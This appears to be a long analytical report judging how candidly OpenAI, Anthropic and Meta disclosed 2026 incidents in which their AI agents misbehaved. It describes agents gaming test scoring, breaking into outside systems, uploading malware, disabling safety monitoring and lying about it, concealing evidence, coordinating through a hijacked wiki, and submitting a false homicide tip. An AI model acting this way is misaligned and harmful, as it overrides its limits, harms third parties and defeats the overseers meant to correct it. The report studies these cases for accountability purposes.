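OpenAI invited METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous behavior, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to study the incident. The two groups published their findings on the same day as OpenAI's report. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) say that they had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming its claims was not part of their job. Their findings are therefore not an independent check on OpenAI's report, although readers could easily mistake them for one.

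The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI limited their examination to the period from June 26 to July 13, and almost all the material they saw dated from July 7 or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. Six were about the models involved and how they had behaved, and the seventh was whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation, and whether the misbehavior was part of a broader pattern.

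Within those limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had initially written in July that the models broke in to obtain the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents did so mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, so that they could fool it.

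The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had separately described the access a thorough inquiry would need. In this case, METR received only some of that access.

| Access METR considers necessary | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
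| Complete records of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, covering a little over 90 percent of the activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, since how the behavior arose in training was out of scope |

OpenAI could also remove anything that was not already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and removed some details of how the main model was trained. The investigators stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing, apart from the removals they had marked. They had secured the right to describe the terms of their access, so readers can judge the limits.

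METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Because there was so much material to read, it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyze the transcripts. The investigators warned that they might not have noticed if the model had misled them. They also admitted that their worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions.

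The investigators nevertheless praised OpenAI as very forthcoming. After they raised questions about the data, it had invited them back twice and given them a much fuller set of transcripts. A LessWrong commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms while taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the NTSB has after an air accident.

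Both views are reasonable, because OpenAI was open about its agents but did not allow scrutiny of its own decisions. Cruise's own law firm had investigated what managers knew and what they told regulators. METR was more independent of OpenAI than that firm was of Cruise, but it had no mandate to ask such questions. Its inquiry is therefore good evidence about the attack but almost no evidence about whether OpenAI had been candid.

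### The German wiki

OpenAI's agents spent about two months posting on DseWiki, a site for German software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The agents used it to share tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. Outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts, partly by rebuilding deleted pages from the site's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

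Circumstantial evidence suggests that OpenAI knew about the wiki in June. Employees also told Reuters anonymously that they had known for weeks. They said executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki*). Reuters published its story on September 4, the same day as the researchers' report. On September 5, OpenAI confirmed the episode and acknowledged that it had not disclosed it, but did not say when it had found out.

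OpenAI had passed up two good opportunities to mention the wiki before then. The first was its August report. The report was mainly about Hugging Face, but it also described agents exchanging messages in May and an episode that same month in what OpenAI called "an unrelated research workload". It even covered attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that played no part in the break-in, partly to give a "more complete account of relevant activity". Agents using someone else's website as a message board would have fitted easily among these.

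The second was a letter from two Democratic members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, who asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident whether it knew of any similar cases. OpenAI replied on August 31 but, according to Ryan, refused to answer their questions. Refusing to answer is not lying, and a company's lawyers may advise against answering lawmakers during an investigation. But after such a specific question, OpenAI could no longer assume that nobody outside the company would consider the wiki important.

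OpenAI said in its defense that it had treated the wiki as a research finding and considered the episode a case of misalignment similar to cases it had already made public. This defense is partly persuasive. Nobody is known to have suffered serious harm, and by the end of August anyone who had read the two reports knew that OpenAI's agents had built unauthorized message boards. Wijk and colleagues had also reported, from conversations with several researchers, that the models had tended to do this since at least May. OpenAI could have removed that sentence if its content was not yet public, but it did not.

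The argument doesn't account for the fact that the messages were on somebody else's wiki, and that the owner had no way of knowing where they came from. When an agent misuses its developer's own server, the problem is the developer's, at least at first.

OpenAI also pointed out, correctly, that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. EU and US reporting duties did not cover misbehavior that caused no measurable harm. But OpenAI had announced the Hugging Face attack within a day without such a standard. The lack of one helps explain why silence about the wiki may have been legal, but is a weaker explanation for why the company chose it.

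Third, OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. Outsiders can't tell who is right. The denial also doesn't fully address the complaint as Nolan reports it, since the employees blamed executives, so both statements could be true.

The European Commission confirmed on September 7 that it had received an incident report about the wiki but would not say when it received it. If OpenAI filed the report in June or July, it was more candid with its regulator than with the public, as McNeil was when it told the FDA about the faulty Motrin. If OpenAI filed only after Reuters called, the report does not count in its favor.

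### The Australian Medicare portal

In the third episode, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to a statistics website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the fullest chronology, based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

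OpenAI does not seem to have noticed the episode at the time. Its security team found it later while reviewing billions of test and training runs, and had documented it internally by August 12. On September 10, at 2:42 a.m. Canberra time, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia provides for the public to report security flaws.

The email described a "security vulnerability". It said a model had found a way to run commands on the server without a private account or password, had read parts of internal program files, and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records or personal information, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence.

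Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the following afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. Staff confirmed the flaw on September 15, and the prime minister's office and the country's cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived. The prime minister announced the breach on September 24, calling its direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". OpenAI later apologized.

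The tabled messages show that officials worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, so the government shares the blame for the last two weeks of public silence. OpenAI was also right not to publicize a flaw that the agency had not yet fixed. But neither point explains the 29 days between the internal record and the email. It is hard to defend OpenAI's decision to send such a serious message to a national government through a public inbox that anyone could use to report a minor website fault.

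It is debatable whether the agent "hacked" the portal. The website was open to the public, and the agent sent its instructions through the ordinary public interface without stealing a password. Someone might reasonably call that exploiting a badly designed website. But the server did things its owner had never meant to allow, and the agent read internal files and wrote one of its own. Services Australia confirmed that there was a vulnerability. The dispute affects how alarming the agent's behavior was, but not whether OpenAI should have told the agency. OpenAI itself said the agent had obtained unauthorized access to another organization's system, which makes this a serious incident.

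In its August 31 letter to Congress, OpenAI declined to answer a question from Ryan and Casar about similar cases. By then, its security team had had a record of the Australian Medicare episode for at least 19 days. The people who wrote the letter may not have known about the episode, but if they did, they declined to answer while knowing of two such cases.

### Why the delays differed so much

The dates below start at the earliest point when the evidence shows OpenAI knew what its agents had done to an outside party.

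| Episode | When OpenAI knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | Days from knowledge to public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 20 | July 20 | July 21, from OpenAI | 1 |
| German wiki | June, exact date unknown | Unknown | September 4, from Reuters and outside researchers; OpenAI confirmed it the next day | 67 to 96 until OpenAI's confirmation |
| Medicare portal | August 12 at the latest | September 10 | September 24, from the prime minister | At least 43 |

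OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident first and fastest, although it was by far the worst of the three. On severity alone, the study of cyberattacks by Amir, Levi and Livne would predict the opposite order. Its other finding, that managers disclose when outsiders already suspect something, fits much better. Hugging Face knew it had been attacked and had found OpenAI's server name, while Services Australia had noticed nothing and the wiki had hardly any users left to complain.

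A more charitable explanation is that the three episodes reached different people inside OpenAI. The Hugging Face attack set off a security alarm, and security teams have procedures for telling victims. Researchers are used to recording strange behavior and writing it up later, if at all. OpenAI acknowledged in its August report that such episodes "do not always fit neatly" into its existing incident categories, and promised to decide in advance who handles them and who notifies the people affected.

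Both explanations predict quick disclosure in July and silence about the wiki. The letter to Congress helps to tell them apart, because the question went to the company as a whole. Poor internal routing might explain why nobody thought of telling the public in June, but it is a less convincing explanation for why the company refused to answer in late August, after spending more than a month reviewing its agents' behavior.

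The Medicare case fits the May forecast least well. No journalist or regulator is known to have been asking about the portal when OpenAI wrote to Services Australia, and the agency might never have found the intrusion itself. An observer who expected OpenAI to stay silent until a reporter called should give it credit for disclosing the intrusion. But the email came only five days after the wiki admission, when the discovery of another hidden episode would have been especially damaging. OpenAI may have been planning to send the email anyway, or it may have sent it sooner because of the Reuters story.

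On the five parts of candor, the same company earns very different marks.

| Part of candor | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Met: public within a day of finding the link | Not met: silent for more than two months | Not met: 29 days to tell the agency |
| Completeness | Partly met: the message board came out 15 days later | Not met: OpenAI did not say what it had known or when | Partly met: a useful technical summary, sent as a routine tip |
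| Unprompted disclosure | Partly met: the victim had announced the attack and held evidence against OpenAI | Not met: Reuters and outside researchers forced it | Partly met: OpenAI told the agency unasked, but the public heard from the prime minister |
| Accuracy | Met: OpenAI corrected its description of the main model within a week | Unclear: no false statement is known, but the accounts of pressure on staff conflict | Met, so far as the documents show |
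| Cooperation | Partly met: generous access for METR, within limits that OpenAI set | Partly met: a report to the EU, but no answers for members of Congress | Partly met: OpenAI offered evidence and briefings, but the documents also describe delays on its side |

Protection for staff had an indirect effect. Employees knew about the wiki when the public did not, and some talked to Reuters, although OpenAI's policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. The episode did not become public through the policy's official channels before the story ran.

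### The reporting framework of September 16

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki episode, it promised that within weeks it would publish rules for disclosing misalignment. It published them 11 days later in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review and place on one of three tracks, according to Fried and Sabin's *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

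| Track | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Six business days |
| Minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Larger investigation, generally for complex cases involving third parties | Longer than 12 business days |

OpenAI may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. It may also delay details for legal or security reasons, or to give another organization time to fix a flaw. The company says it leans toward openness when it isn't sure a case matters.

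The firm deadlines apply mainly to cases that stay inside OpenAI. The Hugging Face, wiki and Medicare episodes all involved third parties, so the framework would probably have put each of them on the slowest track. There are good reasons for flexibility, as in the case of the unrepaired Australian website. But the three tracks govern public reports, and an outside victim needs a prompt warning more than the public does. If OpenAI had held itself to a deadline of 12 business days for the Medicare episode, counting from August 12, it would have had to report by August 28. A report on the wiki episode would have been due by mid-July even if the company had learned of it on June 30.

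OpenAI's own staff decide which cases qualify for disclosure. If the reviewers overrule an employee who thinks a case should be public, the employee can take it to senior leadership. Employees told Reuters that the pressure to keep quiet about the wiki came from executives. If they were right, this option would not have helped much in that case. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October, for reasons they dispute, may also have made staff more careful about pressing a disagreement. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, presented the framework as a voluntary step that might inform shared standards and regulation. The company wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers and regulators.

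OpenAI published its first six reports with the framework. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) lists them, and several were embarrassing. One unreleased model had written itself instructions to disregard its constraints. Another searched for leaked passwords to data services, used one, and made up company earnings figures when it couldn't find the real ones. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that OpenAI sells, added instructions to hide its mistakes. All six cases took place in training runs or with unreleased research models, so outsiders would have struggled to discover them. OpenAI therefore deserves more credit for these admissions than for announcing the Hugging Face attack.

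The earliest incident in the reports happened in October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. OpenAI said it had observed all six incidents in the previous six months, so it apparently found some of them long after they happened. The reports did not include the Medicare portal, which was probably the responsible choice because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before publication.

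OpenAI continued to publish cases and had released 19 by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. A June case published in October can still meet a deadline of six business days if staff identified it in October. The review that found the Medicare episode makes such late discoveries plausible. To check whether OpenAI published on time, an outsider would need to know when an employee first flagged each case and when the reviewers assigned it to a track.

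On October 20 OpenAI described two more recent cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, reported that OpenAI thought the behavior might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. A company concerned only with its image might have offered the harmless explanation and left out the doubt, much as Microsoft had done over its stolen key.

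The growing list shows that OpenAI had become more willing to publish failures it found in its own tests. It can't show which cases the reviewers decided to keep private, because OpenAI chooses both the cases and the track. A list like this in August would have left out the wiki, and readers couldn't have known that it was missing.

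## Anthropic's disclosures in 2026, and what other labs have reported

By the end of May 2026, outsiders had never seen Anthropic handle a serious failure that it could have hidden. On July 30, the company announced that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during security tests. It had managed to contact two of them, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic could probably have kept those two intrusions secret, so its handling of them is better evidence about its candor than anything on record in May.

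### Three intrusions found in July

All three intrusions happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Irregular, a contractor, had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three of its models broke into real systems. Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, so in four separate runs it attacked a real company with the same name, taking passwords and other credentials and getting into a database. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran the software in the hour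 or so before PyPI removed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday, July 24, it had identified the three incidents. It contacted Irregular and the affected organizations the following Monday and told the public that Thursday.

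The State of AI, a news site, objected that Anthropic had found the intrusions only because a competitor went first. This is true, but it is mainly a criticism of Anthropic's detection. The earliest of the three intrusions dated from April, so it had gone unnoticed for about three months. On August 31, Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had missed evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". The company had generally run automated checks on only a sample of the transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

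OpenAI's announcement also made it easier for Anthropic to disclose its own incidents. Anthropic ended its post by listing ways its incidents compared favorably with OpenAI's. The dates Anthropic gave suggest that it had not been waiting for OpenAI to disclose first, but outsiders have only Anthropic's word for them.

The July post does not mention a report to any regulator, but reports under the EU code are confidential, so Anthropic may have filed one.

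### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. On this account, the test setup was mostly at fault, because the models believed the real systems they attacked were part of a simulation.

Some readers took this as an attempt to blame the contractor. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) described the company as "blaming misconfigured third-party testing environments". Anthropic did name Irregular, and it traced the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies. But it also acknowledged that it had not checked every route to the internet before the tests, watched the logs during them, or told the models which systems were off limits. It took on the fixes without quite accepting the blame, writing that it was approaching them "as if the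 responsibility were ours alone".

The July account was more misleading about the models than about the contractor. In an assessment published on September 9, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they said they believed. Its researchers had since re-run Mythos 5 from various points in the original transcript, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but behaved much as before, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

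Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to two faults in the models. It called one "biased reasoning", a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and the other "recklessness", a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It had already named both on August 31, in slightly different words.

The September assessment also weakened a reassurance in Anthropic's July post. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model stopped once it recognized that it was attacking a real company. When researchers re-ran that model, it usually kept going, so the original stop "may have been a lucky outcome". The assessment also states that Opus 4.7 had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked. The July post had described the impact of that incident as the most serious of the three, but mentioned only the data that the model had taken or could reach. Anthropic may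 not have known about the deletions in July, but they matter to anyone judging the damage.

noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* observes that the September document contradicts the July one. It does, as an honest correction must. The correction took 41 days, compared with at least three and a half months for Microsoft's account of its stolen key, and no regulator is known to have demanded it. Anthropic had agreed to an inquiry by METR, though, and may have expected METR to reach the same conclusion.

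Anthropic could have made the correction easier to find. In the July post, it promised updates if any details changed, but the only correction noted there, dated August 3, concerns the name of an evaluation. Someone who finds that post first will still read the explanation Anthropic later withdrew.

Other admissions in September were harder to make, because few outsiders could have discovered the facts. Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that its models might behave this badly. It also found that the new monitors it had built to read models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness would have missed the PyPI attack, because Mythos 5's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing was real.

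### The fourth intrusion and the size of the search

Six of the 141,006 test runs covered by Anthropic's first review made up the three incidents. The review, which relied on an AI agent for the search, missed a set of transcripts in which models had also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August while collecting material for METR, and it contained a fourth intrusion.

The fourth incident dated from January, so the July post was also wrong to date the earliest incidents to April. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally disabled its intended target. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a flaw in the setup kept it from doing so. It then broke into an outside organization's system, gained administrator-level access and read one person's private information, stopping only when it ran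 out of computing budget.

Anthropic disclosed the fourth intrusion on September 9. Its August 31 post still referred to three incidents, although the company had at least found the missing transcripts by then. Anthropic did not say when it identified the intrusion, so outsiders can't tell whether it waited days or weeks to disclose it.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2 percent, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

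Publishing the size of a search helps readers interpret what it failed to find. A company that reports four incidents may have read a hundred transcripts or nearly all of them. But a large number can mislead, as the first search showed when it reviewed 141,006 runs and still missed a whole set of relevant ones. Readers also need to know what a search left out and how often it misses an incident in the material it does cover.

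The second search found all four incidents that Anthropic already knew about, which gives a little evidence of how often it misses incidents. A search that catches half of such incidents would find all four about 6 percent of the time, and one that catches 80 percent would do so about 41 percent of the time. The search is therefore unlikely to be very poor, but it could well be mediocre. The test was also easier because Anthropic knew what those four incidents looked like when it designed the search.

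The figures, seven runs out of 481 million, do not give a rate of misbehavior either, because most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hard hacking challenge with internet access 43 times. The model went beyond the intended limits in nine runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

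### What the UK institute reported

On July 28, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

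In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In a separate episode, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents reused its accounts. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only the vigilance of individual people had prevented it.

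Anthropic wrote in its September assessment that Claude had never tried to coordinate with other agents or conceal evidence of its actions. This statement covered only the four intrusions found in Anthropic's own records, and the company noted that it had excluded the British case. But AISI had reported both coordination and concealment in that case five weeks earlier, and attributed the concealment to Mythos 5. Someone who read only Anthropic's summary would have formed too favorable a view of that model. Anthropic published its own assessment of the British incident on October 23, alongside an independent report.

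AISI acknowledged its own part in the incident. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran, and had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models became more capable. In some runs, a faulty prompt had led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. AISI does not sell Mythos 5, so it had less to lose than Anthropic by describing what the model did. Anthropic earns no credit for this disclosure because it did not make it, but the episode shows how an outside tester with its own records can inform the public without depending on the lab.

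### The false homicide tip

On October 9, Anthropic disclosed more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Its models had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and reached data that required a fee or an access token. They had also used link-shortening services to get around limits on their browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic wrote that it had notified each agency and briefed the White House. It withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request.

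Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the forms it submitted was for tips about unsolved murders in Philadelphia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

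Some coverage put the delay at 81 days, which combines the time Anthropic took to notice the tip with the time it took to report it. The count is correct. An Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), dates the submission to July 18, and the police statement quoted in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* dates Anthropic's warning to October 7.

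Separating the two requires knowing when Anthropic found out. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date as September 28. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), an article on a machine-written site, traces that date to the police statement, which credits Anthropic. The date is therefore only as reliable as the company's account. If it is correct, Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip, nine more to tell the police and another two to tell the public.

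The police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). They had good reason to count from July, since the tip had been in their records all that time. The nine days are a fairer measure of candor, but that is still slow for a single web form with an obvious recipient, especially as Anthropic had contacted the victims of the July intrusions in three days. Anthropic should not have kept the police waiting, even if it wanted to finish reviewing the whole group of cases first.

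According to the same Stochastic Parrot article, Anthropic's report omits both July 18 and September 28. If so, readers could not have worked out either delay from the report and had to rely on the police.

In Anthropic's favor, it voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing failure that nobody else was likely to find. The police didn't know about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, so they would probably not have traced it to an AI model. Anthropic's representatives also met police officials afterward, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). However, the harm was slight, and the case barely qualifies as a serious incident, if it does at all.

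The tip also shows a limit of the 481-million-transcript search. The model submitted it in July, before Anthropic published the search results, but the company did not find it until nearly three weeks afterward. The search may not have covered those logs, or it may have passed over the tip as too minor, and the published total can't show which.

| Anthropic's disclosure | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | When it told those affected | When it told the public |
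|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three intrusions | From April 2026 | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Fourth intrusion | January 2026 | August, exact date unknown | By September 9 | September 9 |
| Homicide tip | July 18 | September 28, by its own account | October 7 | October 9 |

On the five parts of candor, Anthropic did best on unprompted disclosure and less well on completeness.

| Part of candor | Three intrusions | Fourth intrusion | Homicide tip |
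|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Met: six days from discovery to publication | Unclear: no exact date of discovery | Partly met: nine days to tell the police |
| Completeness | Partly met: detailed, but without the deleted records | Met, so far as outsiders can tell | Partly met: detailed about the model, but apparently without the key dates |
| Unprompted disclosure | Met: OpenAI's news prompted the search, but nobody was asking about these cases | Met, though METR was due to receive the transcripts | Met: the police did not know |
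| Accuracy | Partly met: Anthropic withdrew its main explanation after six weeks | Met, so far as outsiders can tell | Met, so far as outsiders can tell |
| Cooperation | Met, if METR received the access it was promised | Met, on the same condition | Met: Anthropic notified the agencies and met the police |

The condition about METR matters because most of what outsiders know about the intrusions comes from Anthropic. For an initial eight weeks, the agreement let METR see transcripts from outside the incident period and let employees give it confidential information. Those terms are broader than the ones METR accepted at OpenAI, but a promise of access does not confirm Anthropic's account.

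### Meta and the same faulty test

Meta, like Anthropic, used Irregular's test environments. On August 5, Meta confirmed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company during a cybersecurity test. The Information had already reported the story, according to Fortune (2026). The Information's report, *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann), relied on people familiar with the matter, one of whom said the model had also changed the victim's internal systems.

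A Meta spokesperson attributed the breach to "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before (reported in The Nightly, *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing*, 2026).

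Anthropic and Meta are the fairest pair of labs to compare because they used the same contractor, had the same fault in their tests and faced the same public mood within a week of each other. Anthropic published a long account before any journalist is known to have asked. Meta confirmed its case after a leak, and Huo (2026) called its statement "very brief and vague" in *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error*.

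Two days later the US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive. She acknowledged that Meta had shared its preliminary findings, but asked when it had detected the breach, when it had told the victim, whether it had told any federal agency, and whether its models had done this before. Anthropic had volunteered answers to most of the equivalent questions about its own incidents. The senator also rejected the contractor's error as an excuse, calling such misconfigurations "unacceptable when the stakes are this high".

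The comparison is limited because Meta may have been preparing an announcement when The Information published the story, and without a date of detection, outsiders can't tell how long Meta had known. Still, its behavior fits the May forecast that it would keep quiet about a hidden fault until a reporter asked about it.

Comparisons with OpenAI are less reliable because its incidents were different. OpenAI took one day to tell the public about the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic took six days to disclose its July intrusions. This doesn't make OpenAI more candid, because Hugging Face already had evidence against it, whereas the victims Anthropic reached had noticed nothing. OpenAI's agents also exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape a sealed environment, while Anthropic's and Meta's models used a connection that someone had left open. This difference affects how alarming the incidents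 were but isn't evidence about the companies' honesty.

### What silence can mean

Blunt Rochester's letter names OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the companies behind the first publicly confirmed attacks of this kind. It does not mention Google DeepMind or xAI, but that is very weak evidence about either lab, since the senator was questioning Meta rather than surveying the industry, and either lab could have published something since.

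When a lab has disclosed no incident, there may have been none, the lab may not have looked, or it may have found one and said nothing. The histories of OpenAI and Anthropic show how hard it is for outsiders to tell these apart. In June 2026, neither had told the public about any intrusions by its agents. Anthropic's models had by then broken into at least two organizations, but the company says it did not know because it had not searched. OpenAI apparently did know that its agents were using the German wiki.

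The law gives labs little reason to search their records for incidents, since a lab can't miss the deadline for reporting an incident it never found. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that duties to report incidents begin only when a company knows about them, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it can be to find out.

Anthropic urged other labs in July to review their own tests. A lab that did this and found nothing could easily report that, along with how many transcripts it searched and which ones it left out. Such a report would be much better evidence of a clean record than silence, though readers would still have to take the lab's word for it.

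## What evidence about a lab would carry weight

Most of what outsiders know about the 2026 incidents came from the labs that caused them. To check a lab's word, outsiders could look for five things: a record of unprompted reports that hurt the lab, an outside investigator who sets the scope of the investigation and can publish the findings, reporting deadlines that someone else audits, staff who can safely talk to regulators and evaluators, and penalties for false statements. All five could hurt a deceitful lab more than an honest one, so they should be stronger evidence of honesty than a safety framework, which every major lab publishes.

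### Reports that hurt the lab

A lab's disclosures carry the most weight when they are embarrassing and nobody else was likely to make them. Anthropic's report of its July intrusions largely meets both conditions, as do the six cases OpenAI published in September, but OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack does not.

A lab could fake such a record by publishing many small failures and withholding a large one, as companies tend to do with cyberattacks. To interpret a list of disclosures, a reader needs to know when each incident happened, when someone at the lab first flagged it, when the lab told those affected, and how the lab searched for other incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic now provide some of this information, but OpenAI's reports lack some of the dates, as does, apparently, Anthropic's report on the false homicide tip.

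### An investigator who sets the scope and can publish

The law firm that investigated Cruise could read everything, but Cruise and GM were its clients. The evaluators who work with AI labs have usually been more independent but had less access.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). Their role would include reporting incidents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then made a similar promise. Anthropic began giving METR this access in October, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors.

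The terms differ a good deal. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes METR's terms at Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes Apollo's, and Transluce published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | Access | What the lab can keep out of the published report |
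|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six researchers with company laptops, office space and internal tools; Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues | Information in set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model design; no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't formally confirm and Apollo can't establish independently |
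| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with selected models, tests and records; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Non-public information, and all results about models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says that its access is not employee-like. Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such assessments, that it expected to deepen the assessments, and that assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz thinks the program falls short of Altman's promise but gives OpenAI credit for starting it voluntarily.

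These restrictions matter more for judging OpenAI's candor than for judging its models. Employees' messages were the best evidence of what Cruise's leaders knew, and OpenAI's assessors can't read its employees' messages. Without prior approval, an employee could not privately tell Apollo that executives were hiding an incident. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, yet such a model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. Apollo may still come across an undisclosed incident, because it will assess the claim that OpenAI's models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use.

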